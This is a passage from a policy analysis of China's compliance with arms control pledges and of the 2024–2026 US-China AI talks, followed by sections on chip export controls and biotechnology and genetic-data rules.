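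The claim also has some support. Liang cites an American scientific study that found tests of 100 to 1,000 tons useful for improving weapon designs, which would have given China a motive. Satellite pictures show new tunnels and boreholes at Lop Nur, though SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites. The analyst Tong Zhao, quoted in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), thinks secret intelligence may support the accusation. The published evidence does not prove a breach, but one is possible.

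Inspectors could settle much of this, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, and both governments are delaying that. China, like Russia, declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada.

The two governments have since begun to discuss the problem directly. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report about confidential talks on China's arsenal and the suspected tests. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026)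 reported that Washington was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. China's response to that proposal will be better evidence of whether it will accept checks than its statements about the 2020 shocks.

### A laser built to injure eyes

In spring 1995, when governments were about to negotiate a ban on blinding laser weapons, the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a portable "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco advertised injuring people's eyesight as one of the weapon's main uses, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995).

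The United States was doing something similar. On 31 August 1995 it approved a contract for 50 prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that, according to the US Army, could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry publicly opposed lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Human Rights Watch thought Perry had worded the statement to protect every existing American laser programme. It thought the wording protected even the rifle, because the army described the rifle's target as enemy optical equipment. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle that October.

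Governments agreed the ban on blinding laser weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and it took effect on 30 July 1998, according to Montalvan (2023), in *China – outlaws of the sea*. China accepted it in November 1998, and the United States in 2009. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind the naked eye permanently, and it forbids using or transferring them but not making or keeping them. Human Rights Watch had asked for a ban on production and a system of verification, but neither was included.

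The usual account is that Norinco built about 22 of the Chinese weapon, the ZM-87, and stopped in 2000, but no inspector has confirmed this. The American press reported in 2003 that North Korean soldiers had probably aimed a ZM-87 at two US helicopters. If they had one, China or someone else must have supplied it, and China would have violated the protocol if it did so after joining.

Chinese companies went on to make other laser guns. In December 2015 the army's newspaper described "home-made blinding laser weapons", in the translation quoted by LaserPointerSafety's *China*. It said soldiers used them mainly to blind targets at short range or to damage laser and night-vision equipment. If the targets are cameras and sensors, as Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns* suggests, the weapons are legal. But RSIS (2018), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists two models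 called blinding laser weapons, a name that suggests they may be meant for use against people.

The most serious published complaints are about harassment. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese forces of pointing lasers at American pilots in East Africa, and in 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors. China denied both accusations. Even if they are true, the rule does not cover temporary blindness. China seems to have given up the only weapon it had openly advertised for injuring eyes and kept everything the rule's wording allowed.

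### The promise to stop stealing business secrets

On 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to benefit its companies. They did not promise to stop ordinary spying. The distinction suited the United States, whose agencies had broken into the Chinese company Huawei's systems but said they did not pass trade secrets to American firms.

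The promise seemed to work at first, but hacking had begun to decline more than a year earlier. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% since mid-2014. Washington had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was bringing the armed forces under tighter control. The threat of American sanctions shortly before Xi's visit probably helped too. Hackers getting better at hiding may also explain some of the apparent decline.

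By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the pledge. That December the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside a regional office of China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies. China called the charges fabricated. The men never appeared in an American court, so no judge has tested the evidence.

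The accused worked for a company in Tianjin, but security ministry officers allegedly directed the hacking, which would make the state responsible. The change also coincided with Trump's trade war, which gave Beijing less reason to preserve good relations. The pledge included no way to investigate complaints and no penalty beyond the sanctions Washington could already impose. It probably reinforced restraint that China had other reasons to show, and did little to hold China back once those reasons weakened.

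### What Washington alleges about germs and chemicals

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) separates "violations", which the government considers established, from "concerns", where it has reason to suspect a violation but has not reached a decision. It accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention and lists China's compliance as a concern.

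One recent concern of the US State Department is that Chinese military medical institutions have studied toxins, including some from marine animals, that could be used as weapons. The toxins could also have medical or defensive uses, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits. China has filed the convention's voluntary annual declarations every year since 1989, but left out the marine toxin research. The department adds that China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance such research.

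The department also believes China had an offensive germ-weapons programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and says it lacks the information to judge whether China destroyed what it had made. China has never admitted to such a programme. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms that China joined the convention only in 1984. Most of the alleged programme therefore took place before China was bound by the convention, but its last few years would have been a serious breach. The department confusingly dates China's signature to 1972, when the government in Taiwan signed.

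The United States has stated its findings with varying certainty. The 2020 edition referred to activities with "potential" military applications. The 2021 edition dropped the word, which The Washington Times (2021) took as a sign of new intelligence, but the 2025 edition again refers to "potential" uses as weapons. Chinese officials missed a meeting on the subject in 2020, citing technical problems, and The Washington Times (2022) reported that they refused to meet for a second year in a row. In 2024 a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the findings as false and said Washington was inventing threats to justify containing other countries. China's refusal to meet was a poor response to the accusation but does not prove it.

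Chemical weapons are different because inspectors can visit sites. China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) reports 701 international inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian chemical plants. The United Nations disarmament office records that China passed its 500th industry inspection in 2024. China had a direct interest in the chemical weapons treaty because it obliges Japan to clear up the chemical shells its army left in China in 1945.

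The United States is still concerned about Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that China "appears to be violating" the convention, a stronger claim than the "compliance concerns" it quoted. Routine visits to chemical plants would not necessarily reveal what a military medical laboratory is doing.

### American withdrawals

The State Department also found that its own country had complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024. But a country can lose the benefit of an agreement if its partner withdraws, even when no one has broken it. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, using a clause that allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice. In 2019 it left a treaty with Russia banning medium-range land-based missiles, after accusing Moscow of cheating. The Federation of American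 Scientists notes that the United States tested a missile of the banned type 16 days after the treaty ended.

The Iran nuclear deal is probably the most worrying example for Beijing. In 2015, China, the United States and five other governments, including Iran's, agreed to limit the Iranian nuclear programme in return for lifting sanctions. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed thousands of centrifuges, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping within the main limits. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal anyway in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, which also hit Chinese companies that bought Iranian oil.

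American law also weakens one treaty that the United States has kept. A 1998 act lets the president refuse a surprise inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention on grounds of national security, and it bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country for testing. China could reasonably ask for the same exemptions in an agreement on AI or genome editing, which would make compliance much harder to check.

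Open withdrawal damages trust less than secret cheating, because the other side knows the deal is over. But a promise from either country still needs terms that leave the other no worse off if the promise ends.

### Where China's promises have held

China has usually joined treaties when it stood to gain from them. The Montreal Protocol brought it money, the Non-Proliferation Treaty confirmed its status as a nuclear power, and the Chemical Weapons Convention put obligations on Japan. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the main exception because it disadvantaged China more than its rivals, although China's leaders may have valued the diplomatic credit and the limits on India.

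Outside observation has also made a difference. Foreign instruments detected emissions from the CFC-11 producers, and Beijing acted against those producers. The most serious unresolved suspicions are about military laboratories and a test site that no international inspector can enter. This pattern does not show that China cheats whenever it can, because a government complying in secret would look much the same from abroad. Secrecy and refusals to meet are also not enough to establish a violation.

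A breach by private firms is also easier to correct than one by the security services. The foam makers had no powerful protectors in Beijing, while the hackers charged in 2018 allegedly worked for the state. An agreement on heritable editing would mostly require China to police clinics, which it already has reason to do, but the deaths in gene-therapy trials show that the authorities may know little about what happens in a hospital. Foreign scientists also couldn't detect edited embryos from a nearby island, as they did the foam makers' emissions.

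Judging by its record, China is most likely to comply with an AI agreement that limits large commercial data centres, provided outsiders can count the chips and China gets something it values in return. It seems much less likely to keep an unverified promise about military AI or secret research, where it would have a strong motive to cheat and a good chance of not being caught.

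## What talks and chip controls have done so far

American officials say the most ambitious commitment they have obtained from China is a promise about military AI, which is unverified. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it in November 2026, and neither government has put it in writing. The talks have also produced a joint statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue and a plan for a warning channel. Washington has continued to restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent. These restrictions have slowed the companies more than the talks have, but China has not accepted any limit on AI in exchange for easing them.

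### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the risks of advanced models and what they called China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. On the same day, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. The two governments had also sent different kinds of officials to the talks. They never held a second meeting and, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

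In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence, which affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had already made the same one with Britain and France in 2022, but the public commitment was new for China.

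The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both armed forces free to use AI to detect missiles, choose targets or recommend a launch. An officer could arguably comply with it by approving a machine's recommendation within seconds. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar who wants to add detail to the understanding, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

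### From Beijing to Washington

The talks revived when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start official talks on AI, and Bessent called this one of the summit's three most important achievements. But the White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef plants and rare earths without mentioning AI.

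Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. A Chinese spokesman confirmed the session but did not say what was discussed. Holding AI talks inside trade negotiations makes it easier to exchange chips for something else, but it also means a dispute over tariffs could stop the AI talks.

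Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month, and each government published its own account of the results. The White House wording below is from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
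| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House and Chinese versions differ only on the date and the name for the technology. The White House said both countries would call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list never uses the phrase. AI is seventh of the eight items on that list.

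Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a threshold, a government can stay silent about an embarrassing accident and still say it has kept the agreement. The channel could still be useful if an AI system attacked foreign computers by mistake and its owner wanted to say so quickly.

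According to China's list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) concluded that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts might make relations more stable.

### Shenzhen and the November round

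Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a regional summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. It does not mention testing or military decisions.

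Bessent announced the military understanding on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of it, including that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first would restrict a drone that chooses its own targets, while the second might restrict only the start of a large operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work, and Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks.

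Xi may well have said something close to what Bessent described, since China publicly supports human control of AI. But unlike the Lima statement, this one has no agreed wording. If a Chinese or American weapon later acted on its own, the two governments could disagree about whether they had forbidden this.

It is also unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 24 November the Chinese business publication Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. By early December neither government appeared to have confirmed that it had happened or published an agenda or list of participants. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's phrase "by November" as referring to the leaders' meeting, so officials may count that meeting, in Shenzhen, as the promised exchange.

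| Date | What the two sides agreed | In both governments' texts? | Limit on capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | – | No |
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | No, it restricts one use |
| May 2026 | To start a dialogue | No, the White House list omits it | No |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Yes | No |
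| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions, according to Bessent | No | No, it would restrict some uses |

None of these items caps the training, computing power or abilities of any AI model, and China was not the only reason. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's September call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the same contrast in Shenzhen. But Xi conceded little, because he asked for coordination and offered no limit on Chinese companies.

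Human genome editing does not appear in the published results of any of these meetings. Chinese experts have raised biology mainly to warn that AI could increase biological dangers, for example by helping terrorists. The two countries renewed their general agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024 but narrowed it to basic research. A negotiator who wanted to discuss edited embryos would have to add the subject to the agenda and probably find different officials, because trade ministries have little involvement with fertility clinics.

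### How chip controls work

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Under the rules, a chip's score is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Sellers need a licence to sell China any chip that scores 4,800 or more.

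| Chip | Approximate score | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | Nvidia sold it to China until the United States tightened the rules in 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Designed for China, blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that July |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | The best chip that China can buy with a licence |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | Huawei's own, so the controls apply to the machines and parts used to make it |

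Companies can design around a threshold, as Nvidia did with the H800. The first rule covered only chips that combined a high performance score with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's computing speed but slowed its connections, and legally sold the resulting H800 to China for about seven months. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

American law applies to many chips made abroad because the factories use American technology, so Taiwan's TSMC can't make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer without permission. Washington also restricts the sale of chipmaking machines and advanced memory, and has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to add their own controls.

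Smugglers get round some of the chip controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Renting chips abroad was easier and usually legal. A Chinese laboratory could train a model on Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, because the chips never entered China.

A new rule from the US Commerce Department is meant to close that route. It was issued on 16 November 2026 and took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Enforcing it will be harder than controlling a shipment, because a data centre's owner has to know who is behind each customer, and a Chinese laboratory could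 rent through a company registered elsewhere.

### What the controls have slowed

Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese open-weight model, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to data centres abroad, according to unnamed sources in a November 2026 *Business Times* report. Moonshot would benefit from persuading Washington to relax the rule, but its forecast fits DeepSeek's experience.

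If Moonshot is right, the new rule could widen the three-month gap in public models considerably. So far the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing more than the quality of their best models. Chinese laboratories have made up some of the difference by using more efficient methods and copying the outputs of American models. Better methods would probably have appeared anyway, because American companies also want to save money, but a shortage of chips makes finding them more urgent.

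The controls also do little to stop Chinese models from spreading, because users can run open-weight models on their own chips. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Record. These companies can run Chinese models on Nvidia chips in American data centres, and no rule on exports to China prevents this. Bessent answered that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

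China's own chips have improved, but not enough to replace Nvidia's. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips with one of 72 newer Nvidia chips. Huawei's had about 1.7 times the computing power but used nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so it can accept this inefficiency more easily than most countries. Making enough chips is a bigger problem, because its factories can't buy the best machines. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind".

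Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders for the H200 while it tried to build its own supply. China's internet regulator had already told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, according to the *Financial Times*. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now to depend less on the United States later. The low orders could also mean that Chinese buyers object to the price or the licence conditions, or are waiting for something better.

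### Biotechnology under separate rules

In December 2025 Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, Washington's main law against Chinese biotechnology companies, as part of the annual defence law. It bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", and from hiring contractors that use such a company for government work. Early drafts named BGI and the drug contractor WuXi AppTec, among others. The final text names no companies, but it covers biotechnology firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes BGI. The White House budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish a fuller list.

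The ban will begin only after officials rewrite the government's purchasing rules, and existing contracts get five more years. Private laboratories that do no federal work can still buy Chinese equipment. The law may reduce America's dependence on Chinese suppliers, its main purpose, and some Chinese firms will lose business, but it does not restrict Chinese scientists' work on embryos.

The United States has separately restricted the flow of genetic data and cells to China. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars Americans from transferring genomic data on more than 100 Americans to Chinese buyers. That June the FDA said it would stop new clinical trials that sent Americans' cells to China and other hostile countries for genetic engineering.

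China has had similar restrictions for longer, and it revised them on 11 November 2026. The new version bars foreigners from collecting or storing Chinese genetic material in China, or sending it abroad. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) explains that they may study it only with a Chinese institution, after the National Health Commission has approved the project. The commission must also approve any export of samples. The revision simplifies some procedures because the government wants to help its drug industry.

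These rules would complicate any agreement on heritable editing. An international inspector who wanted to compare a child's DNA with the parents' would be a foreigner collecting Chinese genetic material, so China would have to write an exception into its rules or do the testing itself. The American rule could cause similar problems for a Chinese inspector. Both governments adopted their rules to protect their own citizens' data, and neither government's rules limit what a country may do with its own people's genomes.

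Chip controls offer little help in genomic AI, as Bill Drexel conceded. Evo 2, the model of DNA described earlier, has about 40 billion weights and trained on about 9 trillion letters. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per letter:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 200 times as many as the genomic model Evo 2. Running at 40% of full speed, 2,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips could train a model of Evo 2's size in about 40 days. A Chinese team may not need to, because Evo 2's weights are public. Polygenic scores need even less computing power. Researchers can calculate them on ordinary servers, but data from large numbers of people who have taken good tests are scarce.

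A chip limit would have to be close to the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty to stop a project of this size. A limit that strict would also stop a great deal of medical research that both governments want.

### A reason to bargain or a reason to refuse

Restrictions have led Beijing to negotiate over trade. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales of the H20 chip to China, and China restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American carmakers need. Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal over the magnets. Both governments tightened restrictions again that autumn. The United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and China announced much broader controls on rare earths.

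The two presidents called off both measures at a summit in South Korea. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that Washington delayed its rule on affiliates until 10 November 2026. China, in return, would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In September 2026 the presidents extended the trade truce by two months, though the White House was still asking for rare-earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels".

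These deals are equally good evidence that China will trade something it values for relief from American controls and that it can win concessions with controls of its own. Beijing got the affiliates rule suspended by threatening supplies to American factories, without accepting any limit on its AI. Each round also gave both governments a reason to find other suppliers, which would weaken the next threat.

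The evidence for refusal is strongest in AI. The Chinese delegation used the first official talks, in Geneva, to protest against the restrictions. In 2026 officials in Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan to combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls, and Cai Cuihong objected to restricting civilian AI in the name of security. If China's leaders believe the controls are meant to keep the country permanently behind, they have little reason to think that accepting a cap would end the controls.

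China has stayed in the talks, though. On 6 November 2026 Vice Premier He Lifeng complained to Bessent about recent American restrictions, but Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that both sides agreed during the call to keep strengthening cooperation. Xi then met Trump on the day the rule on overseas data centres took effect, and asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Beijing may have decided that talks which demand so little are worth continuing whatever Washington does about chips.

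No American administration has publicly offered to relax a chip control if China limited its AI models, so it is not known whether China would accept such an exchange. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and later the H200 for 25%. His officials have also traded access to chips for minerals. An offer made in return for limits on AI would probably have to include chips better than the H200, since China is buying few H200s, and it would lose value as Huawei's chips improved. Washington could now also offer to relax the rule on rented computing, because Moonshot and other laboratories evidently want that access back.
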